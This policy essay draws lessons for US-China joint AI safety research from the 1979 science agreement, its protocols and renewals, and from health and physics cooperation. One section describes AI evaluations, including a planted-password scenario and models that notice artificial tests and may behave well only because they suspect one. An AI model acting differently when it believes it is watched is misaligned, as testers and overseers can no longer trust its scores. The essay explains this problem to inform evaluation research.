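# What Four Decades of the US-China Science Agreement Imply for Joint AI Safety Work

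## How the agreement works and what AI safety cooperation would involve

The US-China Agreement on Cooperation in Science and Technology is the framework for joint research between agencies of the two governments. President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed it in Washington on January 31, 1979, a month after their countries opened diplomatic relations. Agencies have used it for joint work on earthquakes, public health, particle physics, crops and nuclear power plant safety. The agreement lapsed in August 2024, and that December the governments renewed it for five years in a narrower form. According to a State Department statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the renewed agreement does not help to develop "critical and emerging technologies", the US government's category for sensitive fields including AI, semiconductors and quantum computing.

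In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a direct line for AI incidents. For American and Chinese specialists to also do joint research, such as testing advanced AI models or studying how they fail, someone would have to decide who takes part, who pays, who may see the data and who owns the results. Officials from both countries have been settling these questions in other fields since 1979, with mixed success, and their experience is the best available evidence of what might work for AI.

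### Why the two governments signed

Relations between China and the Soviet Union soured from the late 1950s, and by 1969 their soldiers were fighting on the border. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, wanted closer ties with Beijing to weaken Moscow. DeMarco (2024), in *From Collaboration to Controversy*, traces the reasoning through American and German archives. A modern, technically strong China would better check Soviet power, so helping Chinese science served American interests even if American scientists learned little in return. Chinese leaders also wanted better relations, which eased their fear of facing two powerful enemies at once.

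Deng was mainly concerned with problems at home. The Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 had badly damaged Chinese universities and laboratories, and leftists in the Communist Party had labelled people who sought contact with foreigners as traitors. Deng put science and technology at the centre of economic recovery, and agreements with more advanced countries were a way to get training and equipment.

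The two sides could also take up science before they could take up much else. Without diplomatic relations the governments had few official channels, but scientists could travel. Some 100 American scientists and scholars had gone to China by the end of 1972, the year of President Nixon's visit, according to the U.S. Department of State's *United States – China Science and Technology Cooperation* (2006), a report to Congress. In July 1978 Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, led a delegation to Beijing that included the heads of NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Richard Atkinson, then head of the National Science Foundation, told DeMarco that he was not thinking about Soviet strategy or trade: "We really believed that international science cooperation was just a good thing."

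The Chinese leadership, however, wanted normal diplomatic relations before scientific cooperation, even though China had more to gain from the science. DeMarco argues that this was because China hoped to win American concessions on Taiwan and could meanwhile get technology from Western countries that already recognised it.

The United States also had commercial motives. American firms were trailing European competitors in technology sales to China, and Chinese buyers needed trained technicians before they could use what they bought. Carter's officials also hoped for Chinese oil, though the reserves turned out to be smaller than they thought. In 1979, Benjamin Huberman of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy estimated that the United States would be the "net beneficiary" of China's development for 10 to 20 years. The scientific benefits came sooner than many agencies had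 expected. In 1987 the same office, by then under President Reagan, reported considerable benefit to American science and admitted that agencies had at first focused more on Chinese priorities than on their own.

Few people in Washington opposed the agreement, but many had doubts. The Carter administration had kept Congress out of the negotiations for fear of leaks, and at the first hearings, in May and June 1979, members asked about lost jobs, military uses, intellectual property and the freedom of American researchers in China. Most of these concerns came up again in the recent debate. The hardest practical problem was dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, and the negotiators left it out of the agreement. American agencies and a committee of Western governments went on deciding export licences case by case, so the Reagan administration could ease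 the controls on China in 1981 without changing the agreement. DeMarco concludes that Congress and the agencies can now restrict cooperation on AI or quantum computing through separate rules and leave the agreement itself broad.

### A Chinese draft and an American reply

The agreement's wording came largely from Beijing. In January 1978, China signed a science agreement with France, its first with a Western country for which the Chinese side had written the text. It signed a similar one with West Germany that October. On January 1, 1979, the day the United States and China established diplomatic relations, Chinese officials sent the Americans a draft that closely resembled both. Two days later, the Americans sent back a counter-draft that kept much of the Chinese text and named seven fields: agriculture, energy, space, health, environment, earth sciences and engineering.

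The Chinese negotiators resisted American additions on intellectual property, correctly noting that Chinese law at the time had no basis for them, and questioned the guidelines on who should pay for exchanges. They wanted the agreement to look like the others they had signed. DeMarco attributes this to a wish not to depend too much on any one country, and to some rigidity and nervousness.

The final text has only eleven articles, and the USC U.S.-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979* reproduces it in full. Article 5 provides only that later accords "may cover" the two disputed subjects, intellectual property and funding. DeMarco therefore places the real bargaining, then and now, in the sub-agreements negotiated between agencies with a concrete interest in the work.

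The order of events fits this account, since some of the working arrangements are older than the agreement that now covers them. American and Chinese agencies reached understandings on student exchange, agriculture and space technology during 1978, and the two governments later brought these under the agreement through an exchange of letters. An accord on high energy physics has the same date as the agreement.

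### The legal form

Under American law this is an executive agreement, so the president's officials can sign it, extend it or let it expire without the Senate vote a treaty would need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). The State Department negotiates and oversees it, along with about 60 similar agreements with other partners. Congress can get involved in other ways. In a defence law for 2003, it required regular reports on what the agreement was doing for China's economy, military and industry, and it kept that requirement in force until 2016.

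The agreement imposes very few obligations. Cooperation is subject to each country's laws and to the availability of funds. The governments promise their "best efforts" to let people and equipment in and out and to give access to places, institutions and data. Scientists from third countries may join if both sides consent. Information from joint projects may go to scientists worldwide through the usual channels unless an implementing accord provides otherwise. Article 3 allows joint "research, development and testing", among other activities.

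Scholars disagree somewhat about how far the agreement reaches. Simon and Wagner (2025), in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, say it formally governs only work between the two governments but sets the tone for universities, companies and professional bodies. DeMarco finds the 1979 text looser than most American science agreements, which keep more strictly to government programmes. Both readings are fair, because the governments undertake in Article 4 to "encourage and facilitate" contacts between universities and other institutions, but a university researcher needs no protocol to write a paper with a Chinese colleague. The agreement's reach matters a good deal for AI, because private companies build the models that governments would want to test.

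### Protocols, annexes and how people count them

A protocol is an agreement between two agencies, one from each country, for a single field. Each protocol has its own term, usually five years. A typical early one covered metrology (the science of measurement) and standards (the technical rules based on it). The US National Bureau of Standards signed it on May 8, 1979 with China's State Bureau of Metrology and State Bureau of Standardization, and in 1984 the two sides extended it to 1989, according to the National Academies' *Protocols and Memoranda of Understanding Under the U.S.-PRC Agreement on Cooperation*, a list from the mid-1980s. The protocol on hydroelectric power, from August 1979, expired in August 1984 and the agencies had no plans to extend it, but the main agreement continued. Protocols can also outlast the main agreement, at least on paper, because under Article 11 its end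 does not affect accords already made under it.

Many protocols have annexes that set out individual projects. The National Academies' list has 25 protocols and similar accords, several already expired, with more than 50 annexes in total. Eight of the annexes covered earthquake studies.

This nesting explains much of the confusion over numbers. The Congressional Research Service estimates 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements, and DeMarco gives the same figures. Quincy Institute's *Bridging the Divide*, a policy note in favour of renewal, refers to more than 40 protocols, while Zhang (2024), in *Renewed US-China science pact advances cooperation despite tech wars*, puts the number at nearly 100. In 2006 the State Department counted more than 26 active protocols and over 60 annexes, or nearly 90 documents. Counting only the protocols therefore gives a total of roughly 25 to 40, and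 adding the annexes gives 70 or more. Zhang's figure probably includes annexes, lapsed protocols, or both. These totals are a poor measure of how much research takes place, since an agency can keep a protocol in force and do very little under it.

On the American side the Departments of Agriculture, Energy, and Health and Human Services hold the most accords.

### The Joint Commission and the money

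The Joint Commission, made up of senior officials from both countries, oversees the protocols and plans and reviews the work. Its co-chairs are the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and China's minister of science and technology. (Until 1998 the Chinese co-chair headed the State Scientific and Technological Commission, which the ministry replaced.) The same two offices are the "executive agents", each responsible for coordinating its own country's agencies. Some protocols also have their own joint committee. Under one accord in the archive of The American Presidency Project, this committee meets about once a year, takes direction from the Joint Commission and reports to it.

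The State Department acknowledged in 2006 that the commission "has no permanent existence" and exists only when it meets, with a membership that varies greatly from meeting to meeting. Between meetings, two executive secretaries, one from the State Department and one from the Chinese ministry, bring working-level delegations together. The delegations review the protocols one by one, look for fixes to problems and negotiate any changes to the text.

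Under the 1979 text, the commission should ordinarily meet every year, but in practice the governments settled on every two years and met even less often than that. The first meeting took place in Beijing in January 1980 and the 16th on November 3, 2016, an average of one every two and a half years, according to China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *16th China-U.S. Joint Commission Meeting on S&T Cooperation Held in Beijing* (2016). The pace was similar between the 11th meeting, whose minutes are dated October 12, 2004 (U.S.-PRC Joint Commission on Scientific and Technological Cooperation, *Minutes of the 11th Meeting*, 2004), and the 13th, on October 15, 2009 (China's Ministry of Science and Technology, *13th Session of Sino-US S&T Cooperation Joint Committee Held in US*, 2009). That pace is workable for earthquake research, but AI companies release new models every few months, and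 a commission that meets this rarely could not keep up with them.

The governments created no common fund. The two sides cover costs "as mutually agreed" in each accord, and all activity depends on the money available. In effect, the agencies pay out of their own budgets, so a protocol that no agency wants to finance is not carried out.

### Renewals to 2018

For most of the agreement's life, the two governments renewed it every five years as a formality, but renewal became difficult starting in 2016.

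- **January 31, 1979.** Carter and Deng sign the agreement for five years.
- **January 12, 1984.** The governments extend it for another five.
- **1991.** After a long negotiation they add the IP annex, on who owns inventions and data from joint work.
- **April 2001.** They renew by an exchange of diplomatic notes. The next renewal falls due in April 2006.
- **January 2011.** John Holdren, the White House science adviser, and Wan Gang, China's science minister, sign another renewal.
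- **April 2016 to August 2017.** For the first time the governments resort to short extensions, while they argue over intellectual property. One of these is the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol Amending and Extending the Agreement* (2017), dated June 5.
- **January 30 and 31, 2018.** Officials sign a further extension, the text of which is the U.S. Department of State's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018). It takes effect retroactively, from October 27, 2017.
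- **June 22 and 27, 2018.** They sign yet another, which the U.S. Department of State (2018) published under the same title.
- **September 17 and 22, 2018.** They amend the IP annex and extend the agreement to August 2023, in a protocol that the U.S. Department of State (2018) again published as *Scientific and Technological Cooperation*.

The Congressional Research Service dates the 2018 amendments to June 27, but the June protocol only extends the agreement, and the September protocol amends it. Officials had apparently let the agreement lapse for three months, then closed the gap in January 2018 by backdating an extension.

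### What AI safety cooperation would consist of

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, summarise a contract, explain a step in a chemical synthesis and operate a computer. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text and other data, then on human judgments and tasks with checkable answers, rather than programming each ability separately. They then find out what it has learned, but even they have no complete list of what it can do, so testing matters much more than it does for ordinary software.

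Evaluations are the structured form of that testing. Some measure ability, such as whether a model can find and exploit a security flaw in a program or give useful help to someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. The testers write a set of tasks, run the model on each many times because its answers vary, and compare its scores with those of human experts. Other evaluations examine conduct, such as whether a model with access to a company's files stays within its instructions. Others test the safeguards by trying to persuade or trick the model into doing what its makers trained it to refuse.

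Besides testing, AI risk research covers why models behave in ways their makers did not intend, how to train them not to, how to interpret the computations inside them, and how to monitor them once they are in use. It also covers misuse by criminals or hostile states.

In the United States, the main government body for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models largely through voluntary arrangements with the companies. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which signed the 1979 metrology protocol under its earlier name, the National Bureau of Standards. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has tested models for knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Britain has its own AI Security Institute.

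China has no exact counterpart to CAISI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, requires safety assessments before companies offer generative AI services to the public. Much of the technical work happens in state-backed institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent them to foreign AI safety institutes. The association is a network rather than a government agency with its own staff and legal powers, so an American agency that wanted to sign a protocol would first have to work out which Chinese institution to approach.

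Even with the right partners, both sides would lack a reliable instrument. An earthquake does not change when somebody installs a seismometer, but an AI model may act differently when it suspects a test. For example, to find out whether a model will break rules to finish a job, testers might invent a company, give the model an email account and a task, and leave a password where the model can find it. The invented office is tidier than a real one, since the company has a generic name and every file relates to the temptation. The model has also probably read descriptions of similar experiments in its training data. Testers have seen models write, in their working notes before answering, that a scenario looks artificial. If such a model leaves the password alone, the score doesn't show whether it would also behave well in a real office or behaved well because it took the office for a test.

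Testers have partial remedies for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. They can build more realistic scenarios, but this takes time and may require real people's data. They can read the model's notes for signs of suspicion, but the notes may not include everything that affects its answer. Researchers have also tried to find the internal activity associated with suspicion and reduce it during the test, but this technique is still experimental. If an American and a Chinese laboratory ran the same unrealistic scenario and got the same reassuring score, they would learn very little from the matching results.

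So joint work would have to include research on the methods themselves. Scientists in older fields such as seismology can publish their data without making it less useful, but a published AI test scenario can end up in the next model's training data, which makes it a much weaker test. The 1979 agreement allows results to be shared with the world's scientists by default. That would be the wrong default for test materials, so an accord on evaluation would need to use the exception in Article 8 from the start.

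## Public health: the folic acid trial, influenza samples and coronavirus research

The two governments signed a health protocol in June 1979, and their scientists have worked together both under it and outside it. In the 1990s, American and Chinese researchers showed that a cheap folic acid pill alone prevents a common group of birth defects. The two countries' disease-control agencies then built a flu surveillance network that identified a dangerous new virus within days in 2013. By 2020, however, flu samples had arrived late, the American health office in Beijing had lost most of its staff, and a research grant in Wuhan had become part of the bitter argument over where COVID-19 came from.

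### The folic acid study

The neural tube, which grows into an embryo's brain and spinal cord, closes within the first 28 days of pregnancy, before many women know they are pregnant. When it fails to close, the child may have spina bifida, the leading cause of childhood paralysis, or anencephaly, which ends in miscarriage, stillbirth or death within days. Earlier trials had shown that folic acid, a B vitamin, could prevent many of these defects, but they had used higher doses or combined it with other vitamins. R. J. Berry, an epidemiologist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told HealthDay that no other study had examined folic acid alone at 400 micrograms a day.

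Northern China was a good place to fill the gap. The defects were almost five times as common there as in the south, so a study could reach a clear answer with fewer people. Researchers would need about 10,000 women who take no pills to see 50 affected pregnancies in the north, compared with 50,000 in the south. Chinese couples also had a health examination before marrying, so health workers could reach women before they conceived.

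The CDC and Beijing Medical University built the study into a public health campaign that ran from 1993 to 1995 in one northern and two southern provinces. Health workers asked women to take a 400-microgram pill every day from the premarital examination to the end of the third month of pregnancy, and recorded who did. *Prevention of neural-tube defects with folic acid in China* (Berry et al., 1999) reports 102 fetuses or infants with neural-tube defects among 130,142 women who had taken the pills at any time before or during pregnancy, and 173 among 117,689 women who had taken none.

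Those totals give rates of 0.78 and 1.47 cases per 1,000 women, a reduction of a little under half. They probably understate the effect because they include women who started the pills too late to protect the embryo. The better comparison is between women who took the pills around the time of conception and women who had registered before becoming pregnant and took none. The first two rows below are the published rates, and the other rows are calculated from them.

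| | Northern province | Southern provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per 1,000 pregnancies, no pills | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Cases per 1,000 pregnancies, pills around conception | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Cases prevented per 1,000 pregnancies | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Reduction in risk | 3.8 ÷ 4.8 = 79% | 0.4 ÷ 1.0 = 40% |
| Pregnancies for each case prevented | about 260 | 2,500 |

Berry and colleagues estimated a 41% reduction in the south, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 64%. The pills almost certainly helped there, but the size of the effect is uncertain. For the north they emphasised a reduction of 85% (62% to 94%), which applies only to women who took more than four-fifths of their pills. The CDC's *Folic acid use in China reduces neural tube birth defects* (1999) put that figure in its headline, and it is the one people tend to repeat. The 79% is a better guide to what a campaign can achieve, since many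 women miss pills.

The study did not randomly assign women to take the pills, though people often call it a trial. Women who took them consistently may also have eaten better or had healthier pregnancies for other reasons. But the earlier randomised trials also found a benefit, and careful habits alone are unlikely to cut a risk by four-fifths.

American policy was already in place when the results came out in November 1999. The Public Health Service had recommended 400 micrograms a day for all women who could become pregnant in 1992, and food companies had to add folic acid to enriched flour and bread from January 1998. The study directly supported that advice at the recommended dose. Because the southern Chinese rate was close to the American one, the CDC (2005) reasoned that women in the United States could lower their risk with the same pill, and it used the findings to promote prevention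 around the world. The researchers also studied the same women again to test a suspicion that folic acid caused miscarriages, and found that it did not.

China moved more slowly. In 2001 its health ministry and its federation for disabled people made higher folic acid use a main target of a national plan to prevent birth defects. In 2009 the central government added folic acid pills for rural women to its package of public health services, according to *Socioeconomic inequality in periconceptional folic acid supplementation in China*. The folic acid trial was probably one of several reasons for these measures.

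### How the flu network worked

A flu network has no end date because the virus keeps changing. Vaccine makers need to know which strains are circulating, and they need samples of them.

In China the process starts at "sentinel" hospitals, which count patients with flu-like illness and take swabs from some of them. A nearby laboratory tests each swab for flu genes and, if it can, grows the live virus in cells or eggs. The Chinese National Influenza Center in Beijing, part of China's disease-control agency (China CDC), reads the genes of selected viruses and checks whether current vaccines and drugs still work against them. It shares viruses with the other collaborating centres of the World Health Organization (WHO), including the American CDC's flu laboratory in Atlanta. These centres help the WHO choose the strains for each season's vaccine. For more dangerous viruses they prepare candidate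 vaccine viruses, the seed stock that manufacturers would need in a pandemic.

The American and Chinese flu laboratories first discussed working together in 1978 and signed agreements in 1989, when the CDC began paying for training and specimen sharing. Progress was slow. In 2000 China's flu surveillance system had only 8 laboratories and 31 hospitals, and its data were often late or incomplete. The SARS epidemic of 2003 made the work more urgent for both sides, and in 2004 they signed a larger agreement. *A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* (Shu, Song and colleagues, 2019) reports that by 2014 the system had grown to 408 laboratories and 554 hospitals. It processed 455,180 specimens that year, up from 38,039 in 2006.

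Beijing paid for most of this, including $46 million in 2009 alone. American money went to training, quality checks and new techniques, and the two agencies agreed at the outset that the Chinese programme would soon take over whatever the Americans helped to start. Fifteen staff of the Beijing centre trained in Atlanta, some for as long as 18 months, and from 2007 the CDC kept a flu specialist in China. Every year the Beijing centre sent test specimens to local laboratories. The share that identified all of them correctly rose from 87% in 2008 to 96% in 2014, with a dip while the network was growing fastest. In 2010 the WHO made the Beijing centre its sixth collaborating centre for flu. Shu and colleagues work for the two agencies, so they are judging their own programme, but the Beijing centre has also had perfect scores on the WHO's independent tests since 2007.

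Information went both ways. When a new flu strain began to spread in 2009, the CDC sent its genetic sequence to Beijing, where the Chinese centre quickly made test kits for laboratories across the country. On March 31, 2013, less than a week after receiving the specimen, the Beijing centre reported the first known human infection with H7N9, a bird flu, to the WHO. Chinese scientists immediately put the genetic sequences on GISAID, an international database for flu data, so laboratories could make candidate vaccine viruses within a few weeks. *GISAID*, an article on the database, credits this speed to the early release. The Beijing centre also sent the viruses to laboratories abroad.

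American and other foreign experts joined a mission to Beijing and Shanghai that April. Two CDC epidemiologists helped to analyse the Chinese data, and two senior Chinese scientists spent three months in Atlanta learning to sequence the virus in more detail. By April 28 China had confirmed 125 cases and 24 deaths, and doctors urgently needed to know whether many more people had mild infections that nobody had noticed. *Monitoring Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Virus through National Influenza-like Illness Surveillance, China* (Xu, Havers et al., 2013), a product of the joint work, reported tests on 20,739 specimens from patients with flu-like illness in the affected provinces. Only six were positive, so the virus was probably not spreading widely undetected.

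### The late samples

H7N9 came back every year. The wave that began in October 2016 was the largest, with 766 reported cases, and the virus had changed enough that the candidate vaccine viruses from 2013 no longer matched it well. In August 2018, the New York Times article *China Has Withheld Samples of a Dangerous Flu Virus* (Baumgaertner, 2018) reported that China had not supplied American laboratories with H7N9 samples for over a year, despite repeated requests. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biodefence, called this "scandalous" in the same newspaper. Live Science's *China Won't Share Its Samples of a Deadly Flu Virus*, which draws on the same reporting, adds that communication had gradually worsened since 2013 and that China had also refused to share patient data.

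China denied it. *US has received five H7N9 viruses from China since May this year* (Shan and Wang, 2018), an article in the state-owned China Daily, reported that the WHO had confirmed the US CDC received the five viruses. The WHO also said that China CDC had shared 52 flu viruses of pandemic potential since 2006 and was still uploading H7N9 sequences. An unnamed source at China CDC said the centre had sent the five viruses in July and had "always shared viruses".

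The two accounts can be reconciled if China was sharing viruses, but late. Those that reached Atlanta in the middle of 2018 arrived about a year after the big wave ended. The Congressional Research Service, in its summary of the case against the agreement, writes that China reportedly withheld strains "required for U.S. flu vaccines". If that refers to H7N9, the claim is too strong. H7N9 is not in the seasonal flu shot, and laboratories had made new candidate vaccine viruses by September 2017, according to a CDC report, *Increase in Human Infections with Novel Asian Lineage Avian Influenza A(H7N9) Viruses*. The delay still mattered, because scientists need the live virus to test how well vaccines and drugs work against it.

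WHO rules require countries to send samples of potential pandemic viruses "in a timely manner" but set no deadline. An American health official told Baumgaertner that the paperwork, approvals and shipping normally take several months. China was far behind that pace.

### Fewer people in Beijing

The United States was also cutting its CDC staff in China. Joe Biden said in May 2020 that the CDC had had 44 people there and that President Trump had left only four. The 44 included Chinese employees, but four was roughly the number of Americans left. Greenberg (2020) obtained the CDC's own figures for *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*.

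| CDC staff in China | Before the cuts | December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 47 | 14 |
| Americans | 8 | 3 |
| Chinese employees | 39 | 11 |
| Americans in the outbreak programme | 4 | 0 |

Sources differ slightly on the starting figure and its date. Greenberg dates the 47 to March 2019, while Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* dates it to January 2017. A CDC email in FactCheck.org's *Biden Exaggerates CDC Cuts in China* (2020) gives 44 for March 2017. All three agree that 14 remained, so the office lost about 70% of its staff. Most of those who lost their posts were Chinese, many of them medical specialists who had stayed longer than the Americans and knew the local system better.

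Budgets and politics both contributed. Congress had given the CDC about $600 million after the 2014 Ebola epidemic to help other countries detect outbreaks. That money ran out in 2019, and the CDC planned to continue the work in only ten countries, which did not include China. A US official told Reuters that the White House had also pressed agencies to stop funding work in China, which it saw as one-sided. The National Science Foundation closed its Beijing office in 2018, along with all its other foreign offices. The US Agency for International Development closed its Beijing office in 2019, partly because it had lost most of its access to Chinese officials.

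The lost post that has drawn the most attention belonged to Linda Quick, an American epidemiologist who trained Chinese outbreak investigators and was the only US CDC employee working inside China CDC. She left in July 2019 after learning that her job would end that September, a few months before the first COVID-19 cases, according to Reuters' *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*. The US CDC said it cut the post because of China's "excellent technical capability." One of Quick's predecessors told Reuters that funding had been uncertain for years because American officials kept disagreeing about whether China should pay for its own training.

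It is hard to say whether she could have helped. Bao-Ping Zhu, who held the post from 2007 to 2011, thought that governments could have moved much faster with someone in it. Scott McNabb, a former CDC epidemiologist, doubted it, because Chinese officials were suppressing information from their own doctors. The CDC's director could also speak directly to the head of China CDC, who told him in early January 2020 that the virus looked new. Yet China did not acknowledge that the virus was spreading between people until January 20. An American in the Beijing office might have heard hints of this earlier, but only if her Chinese colleagues knew and felt free to tell her.

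On January 6 the United States offered to send a CDC team, but more than five weeks later China had still not let it in. Two American experts went with a WHO mission that ran from February 16 to 24, during which China's reported total passed 75,000 cases. China's foreign ministry maintained that the country had acted in an "open, transparent, and responsible manner" and had promptly informed the WHO and other countries.

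### The Wuhan grant

In 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The Congressional Research Service states that China cut off access to this American-funded work in 2019, but that date looks wrong.

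The most detailed account of the grant is *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. EcoHealth's staff met the institute's staff in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019 and visited Wuhan at least once a year. They told the auditors that calls and emails had continued until April 2020. The auditors found that the institute had cooperated for several years but stopped after the outbreak.

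The US government then ended the arrangement. On April 17, 2020, Trump said he would end the grant (Thomas, 2020, *Under Political Pressure, NIH Blacklists Wuhan Virology Lab*). Two days later NIH told EcoHealth to stop paying the Wuhan institute, and on April 24 it cancelled the whole grant. NIH did not ask for the original laboratory notebooks from two years of the experiments until November 2021. EcoHealth had a contractual right to see them and passed on the request, but the institute did not respond.

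NIH and EcoHealth both managed the grant badly. NIH cancelled it "for convenience", which its own rules did not allow. In July 2020 it had to reinstate the grant, and then suspended it. EcoHealth submitted a report due in September 2019 almost two years late, and NIH did not ask for it until July 2021. NIH had also required EcoHealth to notify it immediately if an experiment produced a virus that grew more than ten times as much as the natural strain. NIH later concluded that one experiment had done so. EcoHealth replied that it had already described the experiment in a routine annual report. The auditors agreed with NIH that an annual report is not immediate notice, but found no evidence that NIH had clearly explained how, or how fast, EcoHealth should give notice. NIH does not believe that these experiments were connected to the virus that causes COVID-19.

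The Congressional Research Service may have been thinking of another event in 2019. *Investigation into Wuhan Institute of Virology Pathogen Databases* (2021), a working paper which argues that the databases could hold clues to the pandemic's origin, reports that the institute's main database of samples and sequences went offline on September 12, 2019. In *COVID-19 origins* (2021), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Yuan Zhiming, a senior scientist at the institute, said that it had closed public access because of "a large number of malicious attacks" on its website and staff email accounts. This is plausible, since laboratories do take websites down for that reason, but foreign scientists have had no way to check it. China's handling of other data has also made the explanation harder to trust. A WHO team that visited in early 2021 could not get raw data. That June, the American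 virologist Jesse Bloom disclosed that the NIH had removed early genetic sequences from Wuhan from one of its databases at a Chinese researcher's request. Bloom recovered the sequences and told Fortune (2021) that they did not settle where the virus came from.

The WHO team judged that the virus had probably come from animals, and Chinese officials treat the idea of a laboratory leak as a rumour. Republicans on the House Oversight Committee consider a laboratory accident the most likely origin. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about where the virus came from. In 2023 the US health department barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from federal funding for ten years, more than the usual three, partly because the department could not communicate with the institute's officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *HHS pulls all federal funding from Wuhan Institute of Virology*.

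### Why the study held and the duty to share bad news did not

The partners in the folic acid study settled almost everything before there were any results to share, including the dose, the provinces, the dates and what they would record. A disappointing result would have embarrassed nobody. But flu samples and laboratory notebooks became most valuable to Americans when sharing them could do China the most harm. A local official who reports an outbreak may lose their job, and a laboratory that opens its notebooks during a pandemic may be blamed for it.

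The wording of the duties made it easy to withhold material, since "timely" and "immediately" leave room for argument. Nobody outside China could tell what had not been sent. In Wuhan, NIH also used its leverage too early. It had a contract only with EcoHealth, not with the institute, and its one real sanction was to stop the money. It did so 18 months before it asked for the notebooks, so the institute had little left to lose by ignoring the request.

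Politics may explain some of this, since relations were friendlier during the folic acid study, but the 1990s had serious tensions too. The campaign's last year, 1995, was the year of a crisis over Taiwan, and the study's results came out six months after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

The response to H7N9 in 2013 is a harder case, because the bad news was unplanned and China, under a standing duty to report, shared it within days. The same centre handled the same virus more slowly in 2017 and 2018, so the form of the duty cannot be the whole explanation. In 2013 Chinese scientists had much to gain from speaking up. They published the first cases in a leading medical journal within 11 days, foreign experts praised them, and nobody accused them of causing the outbreak. By 2018 the two governments were fighting over trade, and by 2020 an admission could have been used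 against China in public. A duty to report trouble seems to hold as long as the reporting party expects to lose little by it, which is a warning for the AI incident channel.

Regular exchange is easier to keep up. A laboratory that sends samples every month isn't admitting to anything by sending them, and people notice when a shipment doesn't arrive. This is consistent with the WHO's 2018 statement that the two centres were still exchanging seasonal flu viruses while they disagreed over H7N9.

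### Health ties in 2026

American and Chinese health specialists who met unofficially in Hangzhou in June 2026 agreed that the climate for cooperation had continued to worsen over the past year. The record of their meeting, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Healthcare Consensus Agreement* (2026), attributes this to worries on both sides about biomedical technology, health data and generative AI. Chinese data laws now limit what researchers may send abroad. China also needs less American help than it did in 2004. By some estimates, it hosts close to half of the world's trials of innovative drugs, and the participants observed that Americans increasingly see it as a competitor.

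Private ties are in better shape. In September 2026 Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing and the China Medical Board, an American foundation, renewed their medical training agreement for five years. The US ambassador, David Perdue, said that competition and cooperation were never mutually exclusive, according to *Chinese hospital, U.S. foundation carry forward century-old ties, eye global health challenges* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The hospital and the foundation have worked together on and off since 1921, and the arrangement does not depend on either government to report an outbreak.

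The official flu link has weakened but continues. In January 2026 the United States left the WHO, through which the two countries' laboratories had exchanged viruses. NPR reported that the CDC nevertheless arranged to join the WHO's next meeting on vaccine strains by video and share its surveillance data there.

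## Particle physics: the Daya Bay neutrino experiment

Particle physicists kept up a steadier official programme than the health agencies, and their results could not embarrass either government. The first large product of their 1979 accord was a particle collider in Beijing. Three decades later, American and Chinese physicists built an experiment beside the Daya Bay nuclear power plant in Shenzhen, near Hong Kong. They used it to measure a property of neutrinos that nobody had yet determined, in a way that gave each side good reason to believe the other's work.

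### The accord and the Beijing collider

In 1969 an advisory panel to the US Atomic Energy Commission argued that particle physics was unusually well suited to international work. According to Symmetry's *30 years of US-China high energy physics cooperation* (2009), the panel reasoned that basic science needs fewer security restrictions, that sharing expensive instruments saves countries money, and that senior physicists, who were on good terms with their governments, could give national leaders a "useful channel". China had no large accelerator and badly wanted one. The Chinese physicist Zhang Wenyu visited SLAC, Stanford's accelerator laboratory, in November 1972 and led a delegation around American laboratories the next year.

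The accord, reproduced in full in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Implementing Accord Between the Department of Energy of the United States*, is short and undemanding. It allowed the two sides to exchange people, information and equipment and to run experiments together, with the costs of each activity agreed case by case. It left inventions to a later annex. Either side could withdraw with six months' notice, but projects already under way would continue.

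A joint committee, with one chair from each country, did the regular work. It met annually to review the past year's research and agree on activities for the next (Jefferson Lab, *37th Meeting of U.S. /PRC Joint Committee on High Energy Physics*, 2016). The laboratories then made their own arrangements. Some items were modest. Around the time of the 2011 meeting, for example, Jefferson Lab in Virginia and the Institute of High Energy Physics (IHEP) in Beijing renewed their joint work on the metal cavities that accelerate particles (Linear Collider Newsline, *Jefferson Lab and IHEP renew accelerator cavity collaboration*, 2011). By December 2017 the committee had met 38 times in 38 years, more than twice as often as the Joint Commission above it.

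The Beijing Electron-Positron Collider, which smashes electrons into their antimatter counterparts, was the first major project after the accord. Americans had never before taken a direct part in developing another country's particle physics. Much of the help was advice. Wolfgang Panofsky, SLAC's director, backed the project and later described it in a memoir. Ye and Fan's study of the Nobel laureate T. D. Lee's part in the early cooperation, *李政道在中美高能物理合作初期的角色及贡献*, credits him with setting up talks between officials, leading the debate over which machine to build and supplying young physicists to run it. Both sides trusted Lee because he was born in China and worked in the United States.

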